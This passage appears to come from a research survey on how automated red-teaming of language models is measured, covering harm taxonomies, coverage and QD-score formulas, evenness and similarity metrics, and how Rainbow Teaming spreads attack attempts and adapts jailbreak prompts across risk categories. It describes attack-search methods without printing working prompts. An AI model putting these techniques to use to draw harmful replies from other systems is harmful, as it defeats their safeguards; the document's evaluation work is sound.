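MLCommons has since moved to 12 categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the finished benchmark, which puts elections under specialized advice, along with financial, health and legal questions. The 12 categories are close in content to Llama Guard's 13, but a search that reached all of Llama Guard's categories except elections would cover 92 per cent of that list and could cover 100 per cent of the MLCommons list.

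The next table shows roughly where the subjects of the first list went.

| First Llama Guard (6 categories) | Llama Guard 4 (14 categories) |
|---|---|
| Violence and Hate | Violent Crimes; Hate |
| Sexual Content | Sexual Content; Sex Crimes; Child Exploitation |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | Non-Violent Crimes (such as making unlicensed firearms); Indiscriminate Weapons |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Non-Violent Crimes (such as making or trafficking narcotics) |
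| Suicide and Self-Harm | Self-Harm |
| Criminal Planning | Violent Crimes (such as kidnapping); Non-Violent Crimes (such as arson and burglary) |
| No category of its own | Defamation; Specialized Advice; Privacy; Intellectual Property; Elections; Code Interpreter Abuse |

Some categories' rules changed even though their names stayed nearly the same. The newer self-harm category includes disordered eating, which the 2023 definition did not mention. It also drops the requirement to answer people in distress only with links to health resources. A supportive reply without a link would violate the 2023 rule but not the current one, so a fall in the self-harm ASR between a 2023 test and a recent one could come entirely from the change in definition.

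Some of the new boundaries are odd. Meta lists robbery and arson as examples of non-violent crimes, although robbery is usually defined as involving force or the threat of it. A human annotator might well put a prompt about robbing a shop under Violent Crimes. A search that stored the prompt there would be wrong under Meta's categories, even though the choice is reasonable by ordinary standards.

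The categories also differ greatly in how bad a failure is. Under Specialized Advice, Meta tells developers that models should not produce content containing specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Taken literally, this makes a correct and useful answer to a medical question a violation. Indiscriminate Weapons covers nerve gas and nuclear warheads. Each category adds one to the coverage figure, and both count equally in an unweighted average of category rates, so a tester who cares about severity has to account for it separately.

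### Coarse lists and fine lists

The Llama Guard 4 list has 14 categories, compared with ten in Rainbow Teaming's. It covers a wider range of risks but groups crimes into broader categories.

A Rainbow Teaming archive with at least one successful attack in each of its ten risk categories covers 100 per cent of that list. Relabelling the same prompts with Llama Guard 4's 14 categories can reduce coverage to 36 per cent, even though the model and the attacks haven't changed. The prompts about fraud, hacking, drugs and illegal guns could all fall under Non-Violent Crimes, and so could a criminal planning prompt about burglary. Terrorism and other violence go under Violent Crimes, discrimination goes under Hate, and self-harm and sexual content have categories of their own. The prompts could therefore fall into as few as five of the 14 categories.

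Much finer lists exist. AIR, a taxonomy compiled from government regulations and company policies, has 314 categories at its lowest level, and AutoRedTeamer, another automated red-teaming system, uses it. Lists this long change the arithmetic of coverage. If each successful prompt gets one label, then

coverage ≤ number of successful prompts ÷ number of categories

A Rainbow Teaming archive holds 100 prompts, so it could cover at most 32 per cent of AIR's list, even if every prompt succeeded and each fell in a different category.

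In practice the prompts would share categories. Suppose a search finds 140 successful prompts, ten in each of 14 broad categories, and suppose for simplicity that every fine category lies inside a single broad one. Coverage of the broad list is 100 per cent. Coverage of the fine list depends on how varied the ten prompts in each broad category are:

| The ten prompts in each broad category | Fine categories reached | Coverage of 14 categories | Coverage of 314 categories |
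|---|---|---|---|
| All concern the same specific harm | 14 | 100% | 4% |
| Are split between two specific harms | 28 | 100% | 9% |
| Each concern a different specific harm | 140 | 100% | 45% |

The main reason to use a fine list is that the broad list cannot distinguish a search that found one trick for each type of harm from a search that found ten. A fine list is also harder for the attacker. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their ten risk categories with 100 specific behaviours, the success rate fell sharply.

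Fine-grained lists also have problems. A low coverage figure may only mean that the search was short. Testing each of AIR's 314 categories with ten prompts takes 3,140 prompts, and ten is still a very small sample. A person or classifier assigning labels will make more mistakes when choosing among hundreds of similar categories than among 14.

A coarse list can hide unevenness as well as repetition, so similar attack success rates across its categories are weak evidence that a model is evenly vulnerable. Meta lists five kinds of non-violent crime: financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. If a tester sends 20 prompts about each, and the model fails on all 20 about cybercrime and none of the others, the attack success rate for Non-Violent Crimes is 20 per cent. If the rates for the other categories are also near 20 per cent, a developer could conclude that the model has a mild general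 weakness when it fails completely on cybercrime.

AIR's categories come in tiers, from broad groups down to specific harms, so testers don't have to choose between the two. They can label each prompt once at the lowest level and add up the results for the broader groups. This would give them decent sample sizes for the broad groups, and they could still check whether one specific harm accounts for most of a group's failures.

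### Harms without a category

Some risk lists have surprising omissions. Inan and colleagues point out that Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments, has no category for self-harm. Their own first list for Llama Guard had no categories for privacy, defamation or false information.

Llama Guard 4 still covers misinformation only partly. Its elections category covers false statements about voting procedures, such as when or where to vote, and its defamation category covers false statements that could injure a living person's reputation. An invented news report about a dam collapse fits neither. Bullying is also only partly covered. The hate category covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, and sexual harassment counts as a sex crime, but repeated insults aimed at a classmate for other reasons don't clearly fit any category. OpenAI's moderation tool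 has a separate category for harassment.

Omissions like these can lower a measured attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on the same 1,040 model replies, 48 of which a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, missed 35 of the 48, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. The missing category probably explains most of these 23 misses, though the tool also made errors unrelated to its list. A red-teamer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how well the models refused to write fake news.

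The first AILuminate benchmark tests one prompt and one reply at a time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out dangers that build up over a long conversation. The benchmark also applies the same standards everywhere, regardless of local law or culture. They list bias as a hazard that later versions might add. Nearly all of these categories are about text. Code interpreter abuse is the only category in Llama Guard 4 that is mainly about what a model does with a tool, so *T-MAP*, which studies agents, needed a different list.

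### How researchers choose their lists

Researchers seldom write their own list of risks. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found that 53 (70 per cent) reused an existing taxonomy, four (5 per cent) proposed a new one, and 19 (25 per cent) used none.

The review covers six major publication venues, searched in June 2025, so it leaves out anything published later and most preprints and company reports. The search terms required "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline" as well as "red teaming", which may have favoured papers that use a taxonomy. More than a quarter of all red-teaming work could therefore use no taxonomy.

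The 53 papers took their taxonomies from a wide range of sources. Wan and colleagues list more than 30, including sets of test prompts, classifiers such as Llama Guard 2, the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a White House executive order. A company's usage policy sets out what its customers may do, which reflects its legal and commercial position. A set of test prompts covers whatever its compilers happened to write prompts about. Because the sources differ so much, two papers can both reuse an established taxonomy and share hardly any categories.

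Rainbow Teaming is also among the 30 or so sources, so some later researchers took their harm types from Samvelyan and colleagues, who had extended the list that Inan and colleagues offered as a sample. Researchers who take a list secondhand can easily miss a caveat in the original paper.

Five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of "harmful", 23 gave none, and 18 left it to the model that acted as judge. When a classifier decides both what counts as harmful and which category it belongs to, its list of risks affects the overall ASR as well as the breakdown by category.

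### Should everyone use the same list?

The best argument for a shared list is that results are very hard to compare without one. Inan and colleagues had this problem when they tested Llama Guard against other moderation tools, because some categories had no counterpart in the other tool and others matched only loosely. They add that even if two lists aligned perfectly, the line between acceptable and unacceptable content could fall in different places. A common standard therefore also needs common rules for where to draw that line.

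MLCommons has tried to supply both. Its working group, which was open to anyone, chose the hazards by consensus, and the standard contains definitions and guidance for judging replies. According to MLCommons, the benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for official tests. Ghosh and colleagues report that each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. A company choosing between two chatbots for a bank could, for example, compare their results on financial advice and know that the category meant the same thing for both. Rainbow Teaming and QDRT archives can't be compared in this way.

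The argument against a shared list is that everyone who uses it shares its omissions. Rainbow Teaming shows how this can happen within a single study. The ten risk categories determined which attacks the mutator wrote. The instructions for GPT-4, one of the two automated judges, defined unsafe content as offensive, harmful, illegal or inappropriate language on the same ten topics. Llama Guard, the other judge, checked replies against the same ten definitions. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the judges with four human annotators, all co-authors, who also followed Llama Guard's taxonomy. The agreement between people and models is decent evidence that the judges could recognise these ten harms, but nobody looked for others at any stage.

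The effect could be larger across a whole industry. If developers train their models to refuse requests in the MLCommons categories, and testers then search those categories with a judge trained on them, the results will improve each year even if the models get no better at handling other harms. Ghosh and colleagues expect developers to use the grades for each hazard to decide where to direct their work, which is a sensible use of a benchmark but means ungraded harms get less attention. They caution that the results apply only to specific hazards and uses and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

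The comparability argument seems stronger for common risks such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, which are on almost every list in some form. Little is lost by agreeing on one definition of each. The blind-spot argument seems stronger for risks that depend on the system. A medical chatbot and a coding agent can do different kinds of damage, and testers who know how people will use a system can identify these risks better than a committee can. Llama Guard's categories are editable, so testers can easily add categories for these risks. To keep the results comparable, they would have to report the added categories separately from the standard ones, since a longer list changes the coverage figure even when nothing else has changed.

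An explicit "other" category for harmful replies that fit nowhere else would help too. Inan and colleagues had one for crime, and more than half of their harmful prompts fell into it, a good sign that crime needed finer categories. A large "other" category in a red-teaming archive would be a similar warning. The category would only work with a judge that can recognise harm outside the list, and somebody would have to read the replies placed in it.

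## How coverage is calculated

Two testers can run the same search with the same list of risks and still report different coverage, because one may count every filled cell and the other only cells with a successful attack. Many studies also report related measures, such as the total quality of the attacks, how evenly they are spread across the categories, or how much their wording differs.

### Filled cells and successful cells

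The simplest formula counts a cell as soon as it holds a prompt:

filled-cell coverage = cells that hold a prompt ÷ all cells

Samvelyan and colleagues used the share of archive cells filled to measure coverage when they searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. Their method filled 97 per cent of the cells, compared with 90 per cent for a version that wrote every question from scratch. The 97 to 99 per cent that Wang and colleagues report for QDRT is also a share of cells filled. This share measures the breadth of a search, but the archive could be full even if the target model refused every prompt.

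A stricter formula requires a success:

successful-cell coverage = cells that hold a successful attack ÷ all cells

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) calls the first figure "visitation coverage" and the second "exploit coverage". The paper studies models that grade the steps in reasoning, such as a solution to a maths problem. Its search looks for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its grade, and stores them in a MAP-Elites archive like those used in red-teaming. An edit counts as a success only if it raises the grade by more than a set threshold. Red-teaming also needs a threshold whenever the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, and changing the threshold changes the coverage.

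If every cell holds one prompt, successful-cell coverage equals the attack success rate (ASR) of the archive. The 92 per cent that Rainbow Teaming reached against Llama 2-chat 7B is therefore both its ASR and its successful-cell coverage. The two figures differ when some cells are empty. If 50 of 100 cells hold one prompt each and 40 of those prompts succeed, the ASR is 80 per cent and successful-cell coverage is 40 per cent.

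If a cell has no successful attack, the search may have failed there many times or never tried. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. The system tests AI agents by planting instructions in material they read, and its final map gives each combination it considered one of four labels: confirmed, partial, failed or untested. The paper doesn't treat a failed attempt as proof that the agent is secure.

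Even when coverage is very high, the worst remaining cell may still be severe. Shihab and Afrin show this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance, the highest being 1. Whenever the search reached a cell, they lowered its severity to about 0.02 to simulate a repair. The highest remaining severity did not fall at all between 55 and 82 per cent coverage, and it was still 0.62 when the search had reached 96 per cent of the cells.

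For any coverage below 100 per cent, the most severe cell could be among those the search missed, but coverage still limits the average severity. If 96 per cent of the cells have a severity of at most 0.02 and the rest at most 0.62, the average can't exceed about 0.04. However, the average matters little to a developer worried about chemical weapons if the search missed that row.

### Categories reached

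Some studies ignore attack styles and count only risk categories:

category coverage = categories with at least one success ÷ all categories

The "Coverage Score" in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search found something. Category coverage is easier to raise than successful-cell coverage. On a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, ten successes, one in each category, give 100 per cent category coverage but only 10 per cent successful-cell coverage. Category coverage also depends on how finely the list divides harms, as with the AIR list.

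If one successful attack is enough to count a category as covered, coverage depends on the number of attempts as much as per-goal attack success rate (ASR) does. A long enough search will cover every category in which the model ever fails, so coverage will no longer distinguish a model that fails often from one that fails very rarely.

### Coverage of a written policy

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a category as covered only after many successes. Its proposal responds to two problems with tests that use a fixed set of example requests: no such set can include every risk, and a developer can train a model to refuse the examples without making it safer in general.

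They replace the examples with written policies, each of which defines a whole class of harmful replies. For their experiments they use the 14 Llama Guard categories. The attacking model receives the text of one policy and can ask for anything that the policy forbids. To test a new risk, a developer writes a new policy instead of compiling another set of examples. Their formula is

coverage = (1 ÷ PL) × Σ [x(p, l) > N]

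where P is the number of policies, L is the number of languages, and the sum runs over every pair of a policy p and a language l. The number of different successful prompts for that pair is x(p, l). The bracket equals 1 if x(p, l) is above the threshold N, and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues allow 10,000 tries per pair and set N at 1,000, so a policy counts as covered when more than 10 per cent of the tries give a new successful prompt.

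The count excludes any prompt that shares too many pairs of neighbouring words with an earlier successful prompt. In the policy experiments, a prompt must also draw an unsafe reply all five times it is tried.

The next table shows the results for English prompts against Llama 3.1 8B. The ASR is the share of prompts that passed the five-reply test, averaged over the policies. The last column gives the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.

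| Attacking model | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on its successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on a more varied selection of them | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

The target model was the same in all three rows, so the rise from nine policies to 13 came entirely from a better attacker. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that high coverage can mean either an effective attack or an unsafe model. To compare models, a tester has to use the same attacker on each. With the untrained attacker, coverage was nine policies for Llama 3.1 8B, ten for Qwen 3 8B and 11 for Mistral 7B.

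The attacker with the highest coverage also found the fewest topics, and its prompts resembled real users' messages less than the untrained attacker's prompts did. Hu and colleagues measured this resemblance by training a small language model on real prompts and comparing the probabilities it assigned to real and generated ones. They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, variety when collecting training data, and resemblance to real messages when estimating how often a product will fail in use.

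The 10 per cent threshold prevents a single lucky success from counting as coverage, but it suits the most severe harms poorly. A search could find 999 different prompts that get help with nerve gas, and Indiscriminate Weapons would still count as uncovered. Reporting each policy's ASR next to the coverage figure would reveal this. The policies also share the gaps of the list they come from. Most misinformation falls outside the Llama Guard policies, although Hu and colleagues call them exhaustive.

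### The QD-score

Coverage treats a cell as either reached or not reached. The QD-score, the standard measure in quality-diversity search, also takes account of how good the attack in each cell is:

QD-score = Σ q(c), summed over all filled cells

where q(c) is the quality score of the prompt in cell c, usually between 0 and 1. This is the same as the number of filled cells multiplied by their average quality, so a search can raise its QD-score by filling more cells or by improving the prompts it has. Against Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT scored 101.3 and the GFlowNets method 89.0, but the average per filled cell was slightly lower for QDRT (about 0.68, compared with 0.71).

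Suppose two searches use a grid with ten risk categories as rows and ten attack styles as columns. Archive A has 50 prompts that each score 1.0, filling five rows and leaving the other five empty. Archive B has a prompt in all 100 cells, each scoring 0.5. Both have a QD-score of 50.

We can't tell how vulnerable the target is without knowing what a score of 0.5 means. If the score measures how harmful a reply is, and the judge counts only scores above 0.5 as harmful, archive B contains no successful attack. If the score is the chance that the target gives a harmful reply, every prompt in archive B draws a harmful reply half the time, and the target is weak in all ten categories. A published QD-score is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain the scale.

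### A higher QD-score for the model that never failed

Something close to this example occurs in Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*. Their grid has 25 × 25 = 625 cells. One axis is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor. The other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. A language model places each prompt on both axes, and two judge models score the replies for harm. Munshi and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with 15,000 queries against each of three models:

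| Target model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Average score of filled cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B, although none of its cells passed the harm threshold and 146 of GPT-OSS-20B's did. This is because the QD-score is a total across filled cells, and GPT-5-Mini has twice as many, though with lower scores. The paper's discussion wrongly describes GPT-5-Mini's QD-score as the lowest of the three.

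Filled-cell coverage is no better a guide to safety here. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an attack method called PAIR filled 63 per cent of the grid and MAP-Elites only 36 per cent, but MAP-Elites found twice as many cells above the threshold (146 compared with 73).

The results also cannot show which harms the models are weak on. The judges score each reply in ten categories, including violence, fraud, self-harm and misinformation, and the search keeps only the highest score:

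Q(p) = max over categories c of JudgeScore(c, p)

A prompt that scores 0.9 for fraud and one that scores 0.9 for self-harm both get a Q of 0.9, and neither axis of the grid records the type of harm. The map would look the same whether Llama-3-8B's 370 cells all contained misinformation or were spread over all ten categories.

Publishing the ten scores for each stored prompt would only partly restore the per-category profile. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest maximum score, so a high-scoring fraud prompt can replace a slightly lower-scoring self-harm prompt. The archive would then understate how often the model fails on self-harm.

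There is reason to be careful with the figures themselves. All three search methods that Munshi and colleagues tried on GPT-5-Mini reached a highest score of exactly 0.50. They take this as a sign of strong safety training, which it may be. But it is odd that all three stopped at the same round number, and that a fourth method, GCG, also stopped at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where other methods reached 1.0.

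The ceiling might come from the scoring scale. Each judge gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a confidence score. A formula that averaged the two, for example, would turn a verdict of 0 and a confidence of 1 into a score of 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's filled cells average 0.47, so most of them must be close to the ceiling. If the rule had been "at least 0.5" instead of "above 0.5", many of the 452 cells might have counted as failures.

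The other problem is in the comparison of methods on Llama-3-8B. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, is listed with a coverage of 7.20 per cent, or 45 cells, but also with 173 cells above the harm threshold. Only filled cells can pass the threshold, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or counts something else, perhaps prompts.

### Evenness over categories

The measures so far do not show whether the successes are concentrated in a few categories. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, address this with two formulas that ecologists use to describe how evenly animals are spread over species. S is the number of risk categories, and pᵢ is the share of all successful prompts that fall in category i:

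Shannon evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln S

Simpson diversity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Shannon evenness is 0 when all successes are in one category and 1 when they are spread equally across all categories. Simpson diversity is the chance that two successes picked at random with replacement come from different categories.

Some studies might apply these formulas to all stored prompts instead of only the successful ones. In the example with two archives, that would favour archive B. The prompts in archive A are split equally over five of ten categories, so its Shannon evenness is ln 5 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.70. Archive B's is 1.0, the maximum. In the table, only a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

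| Measure | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 50% | 100% |
| Cells with a success | 50% | 0% |
| Categories with a success | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| QD-score | 50 | 50 |
| Shannon evenness of stored prompts | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Simpson diversity of stored prompts | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Shannon evenness of successes | 0.70 | Undefined |

Toh and colleagues count only successes, which is the better choice. Without successes there are no shares to calculate, so archive B would get no evenness score.

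Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming with a memory. Its grid crosses 11 risk categories with ten attack styles. For each cell, the program keeps the last three winning prompts with written feedback on how well they worked, and the mutator reads these before it writes a new attack. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming succeeded in 81 of the 110 cells, and the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded in about 59. Ruby Teaming also scored higher on Shannon evenness (0.95 versus 0.89) and Simpson diversity (0.90 versus 0.87).

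Success rates differed widely between categories despite the nearly perfect evenness score of 0.95. All ten prompts about self-harm succeeded, compared with four of ten about violent crimes and none about child sexual exploitation. Shannon evenness changes little when one category has no successes. If ten of the 11 categories had equal numbers of successes and the last had none, the score would still be 0.96.

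Simpson diversity cannot reach 1 with a fixed list of categories, although Toh and colleagues say that both measures run from 0 to 1. The maximum for S categories is 1 − 1/S, which is 0.91 for 11 categories, so Ruby Teaming's 0.90 is nearly as high as possible. Because the maximum depends on the number of categories, Simpson scores from studies with lists of different lengths are not comparable.

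The effective number of categories, e raised to the power −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is easier to interpret. Ruby Teaming's successes were as varied as if they had been split equally over 9.8 categories, compared with 8.5 for Rainbow Teaming.

None of these formulas accounts for how often attacks succeed. A model that fails once in each of the 11 categories has a Shannon evenness of 1.0, and so does a model that fails on all 110 prompts. Evenness therefore has to be reported alongside the ASR.

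Evenness can also mislead when some categories get more prompts than others. Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 write variations of their successful prompts, which produced six about violent crimes and 39 about privacy. The ASR was 50 per cent for violent crimes and 36 per cent for privacy, or about three successes and 14 respectively. Shares based on these counts would make privacy look like the larger weakness, so in such cases it is better to base the shares on the categories' success rates.

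### Similarity between prompts

An archive can have successes spread evenly over every category and still consist of one attack with small changes. To check for this, researchers compare the texts of the prompts. The usual measure is Self-BLEU, which applies the BLEU score for shared word sequences to each prompt and all the others in the set:

Self-BLEU = average over all prompts x of BLEU(x, the other prompts)

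A high Self-BLEU means that the prompts repeat each other's wording. To match earlier work, *PersonaTeaming* reports 1 − Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, so a higher score means less repetition.

When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the similarity filter in Rainbow Teaming, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 92 to 99 per cent of archived prompts. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to one another, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. This suggests that the search was copying its best prompts much more, a problem that the coverage figures would not have shown. The researchers note that such copying can help find a weakness that does not depend on the category.

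Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so it is only a rough guide to the variety of harms in a set of prompts. A hundred differently phrased requests for the same phishing email would have a low Self-BLEU, while requests about ten different harms would have a high one if they all used the same long role-play introduction. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the set, since each prompt has more others to overlap with.

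Embeddings address part of this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Researchers can then measure the distance between prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that neither word overlap nor embedding distance ensures variety in risk categories and attack styles, so they built their method around a grid.

The topic counts in *Jailbreak-Zero* also come from embeddings. A clustering program groups prompts that lie close together, and each group counts as a topic. The count depends on how close the program requires prompts to be. A large distance setting merges nearly all the prompts into one topic, while a small one makes almost every prompt its own topic. Hu and colleagues tried a range of settings, and the attacker trained for variety produced the most topics at every one. The comparison between attackers is therefore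 fairly reliable, but the figure of 346 topics means little by itself.

The Vendi Score uses neither a grid nor clusters. It is calculated from the similarity between each pair of solutions and gives an effective number of distinct ones. For a hundred prompts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper on search methods in general, uses the score alongside filled-cell coverage. The result depends on how similarity is measured, and a measure based on wording would have the same weakness as Self-BLEU.

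### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on the question, and most of them need a second figure to make sense.

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the grid did the search explore? | Share of cells filled | Number of tries per cell |
| In how many combinations of harm and style did an attack work? | Share of cells with a success | The judge's threshold |
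| Which types of harm could the attacker produce at all? | Categories reached, listed by name | Number of tries and successes in each |
| Which of two searches did better against the same model? | QD-score on the same grid | Cells filled and average quality |
| Are the successes concentrated in a few categories? | Shannon evenness or Simpson diversity of successes | Overall ASR and the empty categories |
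| Are the attacks copies of each other? | Self-BLEU, embedding distance or Vendi Score | Number of prompts compared |

A developer comparing a model's weakness on fraud and self-harm needs the per-category profile, because all the measures in the table except the named list of categories combine the categories into a single number. A profile taken from an archive doesn't show how many tries the successes took, because an archive holds only the winning prompts. The search may have needed thirty tries or thirty thousand to get ten successes out of ten in the fraud row.

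## How the search spreads its effort and evens out success rates

Rainbow Teaming spends more tries on the cells where attacks are weakest, keeps only the best prompt in each cell, and adapts prompts that work in one category for use in others. These methods make it better at finding failures, but they also push the success rates of different risk categories towards the same high level.

### More tries for weak cells

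To favour weak cells when the program draws a destination, Samvelyan and colleagues give each cell z a fitness F(z), the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the reply to the cell's stored prompt is unsafe. They use this number only to choose destinations. With the preference for weak cells that they describe, the rule is

probability of drawing cell z ∝ e^(−F(z) ÷ t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and t is the temperature, a setting that controls how strong the preference is. A lower temperature makes it stronger. Their safety experiments used 0.1, so for a cell with a fitness of 0.1 and another with a fitness of 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities is

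e^(−0.1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ e^(−0.9 ÷ 0.1) = e^8 ≈ 3,000

The program is about 3,000 times as likely to draw the weak cell. At a temperature of 1, it would be only 2.2 times as likely.

Suppose the ten self-harm cells all have a fitness of 0.1 and the other 90 cells have 0.9. Self-harm would get 99.7 per cent of the draws, compared with 10 per cent if every cell had the same chance. It would keep getting most of the draws until the attacks in its cells improved.

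The published formula is missing a minus sign, both in the preprint and in Samvelyan and colleagues' version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they write in a comment on the same line, and again in the main text, that the rule favours cells with low fitness. Anyone who programs the formula as printed would get a search that favours cells with high fitness instead. In the example, the ten self-harm cells together would get about one draw in 27,000, and the category would look safe because the search had hardly tried it.

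### How repeated tries change the gap

A cell needs only one successful attack, so extra tries raise its chance of getting one. The table gives that chance, 1 − (1 − p)^K, for two categories, one 20 times as easy to break as the other.

| Tries (K) | Success when p = 0.20 | Success when p = 0.01 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 19.0 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 79.7 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 36.6 |
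| 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

After 500 tries, the two categories look equally weak, but the gap between them is four times as wide after ten tries as after one. A tester could therefore report a moderate difference for the same model, a much larger one or none at all, depending on the number of tries.

Rainbow Teaming's budget is among the smallest in the table. A run has 2,000 iterations, and Samvelyan and colleagues give the batch size as 16 prompts in one appendix and 32 in another, so a run generates 32,000 to 64,000 new prompts for 100 cells. The similarity filter removes 24 per cent of them, which leaves an average of roughly 240 to 490 per cell, and weak cells get more than that.

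Favouring weak cells closes the gap faster than spreading tries evenly. Suppose a program has 1,000 tries for ten cells, and the chance p that a try succeeds is 0.20 in nine cells and 0.01 in the tenth. If every cell gets 100 tries, the hard cell has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the program instead leaves each cell after its first success, the nine easy cells take about 45 tries in total. That leaves about 955 for the hard cell, which raises its chance of a success above 99.9 per cent.

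In the finished archive, each cell would hold one working attack, although the first success takes an average of five tries in the easy cells, where the chance of success per try (p) is 0.20, and 100 tries in the hard cell, where p is 0.01.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the tries are independent, which is not true of a real search. Rewrites of one failed prompt tend to fail for the same reason, so 500 of them may be equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent tries. But a search that builds on its partial successes can raise p as it goes. If p is zero, no number of tries will produce a success unless the judge wrongly reports one.

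### Resampling the same prompts

Repetition can produce high success rates without any search. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models. They tried 49 settings for how a model picks its next word and drew 49 replies to each request under each setting. The settings included another kind of temperature, and raising it makes a model's replies more random. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 20 per cent under nearly all settings when they counted a single reply per request, but it rose with the temperature when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies was harmful.

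The average chance of success had hardly changed, but it was distributed differently across the requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, so 49 tries were often enough to get at least one success from them.

The same effect can separate two categories that look equal. Suppose a tester has ten fixed requests in each:

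- In the first category, every request succeeds 20 per cent of the time.
- In the second, two requests always succeed and eight never do.

With one try per request, both categories have an expected ASR of 20 per cent. With 49 tries per request, the first is almost certain to reach 100 per cent, while the second stays at 20 per cent. A search with broad cells would again hide this difference by settling on the two requests that always work.

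In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts they had criticised to Llama 2 7B 50 times, unchanged. At a temperature of 2.0, 83 per cent of the prompts got at least one reply that their judge classified as harmful. The study that introduced the prompts had reported 31 per cent for the same model with one reply per prompt. That study's best attack method reached 88 per cent, and most of the others stayed below 60.

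The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, and some of the prompts were barely harmful. Even so, much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from asking 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers who count the best of many tries show that their method beats plain resampling.

They liken comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-392 rate to running a medical trial that counts survival after three years in one group and after two years in the other. The same mismatch can occur within a single archive. If the program tried 50 prompts in a fraud cell and 900 in a self-harm cell, the profile shows a best-of-50 result beside a best-of-900 result, usually with no note of the difference.

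### Adapting attacks from other categories

Rainbow Teaming draws the parent prompt and the destination cell separately, so a new prompt usually starts from an attack stored in another cell of the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about hacking a laptop. One rewrite changes it to a question about getting into a guarded building, and another to one about getting drugs from a pharmacy. Further rewrites put each of these into three attack styles.

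Starting from an adapted attack helps most in categories where new attacks rarely work. If it raised p, the chance that a single try succeeds, from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would rise from 63 to 99 per cent.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the value of adaptation with two reduced versions of their method. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. With the same 2,000 iterations, both had lower success rates than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B. The from-scratch version also did worse in the search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, with an average fitness of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

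The comparison with the within-cell version is harder to interpret. The full method picks parents uniformly at random and favors weak cells only when choosing the destination. Keeping each rewrite in its parent's cell presumably also removes that preference, which could explain some of the lower success rate.

The similarity filter limits how much the search can reuse a good attack. Without it, the ASR rose to 99 per cent, and the text of the archive became about twice as compressible (a compression ratio of 6.35 instead of 3.10) because so much of it was repetition. With 99 successes in 100 cells, every category must have at least nine successes out of ten. The profile would be almost flat, in large part because the same few attacks filled many of the cells.

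### How uneven an archive with 92 successes can be

The usual figure for Rainbow Teaming against the Llama models, 92 successes in 100 cells, allows much larger differences between categories. The lowest success rate in any category could be as high as nine in ten, if the eight failures fall in eight different categories, or as low as two in ten, if they all fall in one.

| Successes in 100 cells | Lowest possible result in one category of ten cells |
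|---|---|
| 90 or fewer | 0 of 10 |
| 92 | 2 of 10 |
| 95 | 5 of 10 |
| 98 | 8 of 10 |
| 99 | 9 of 10 |

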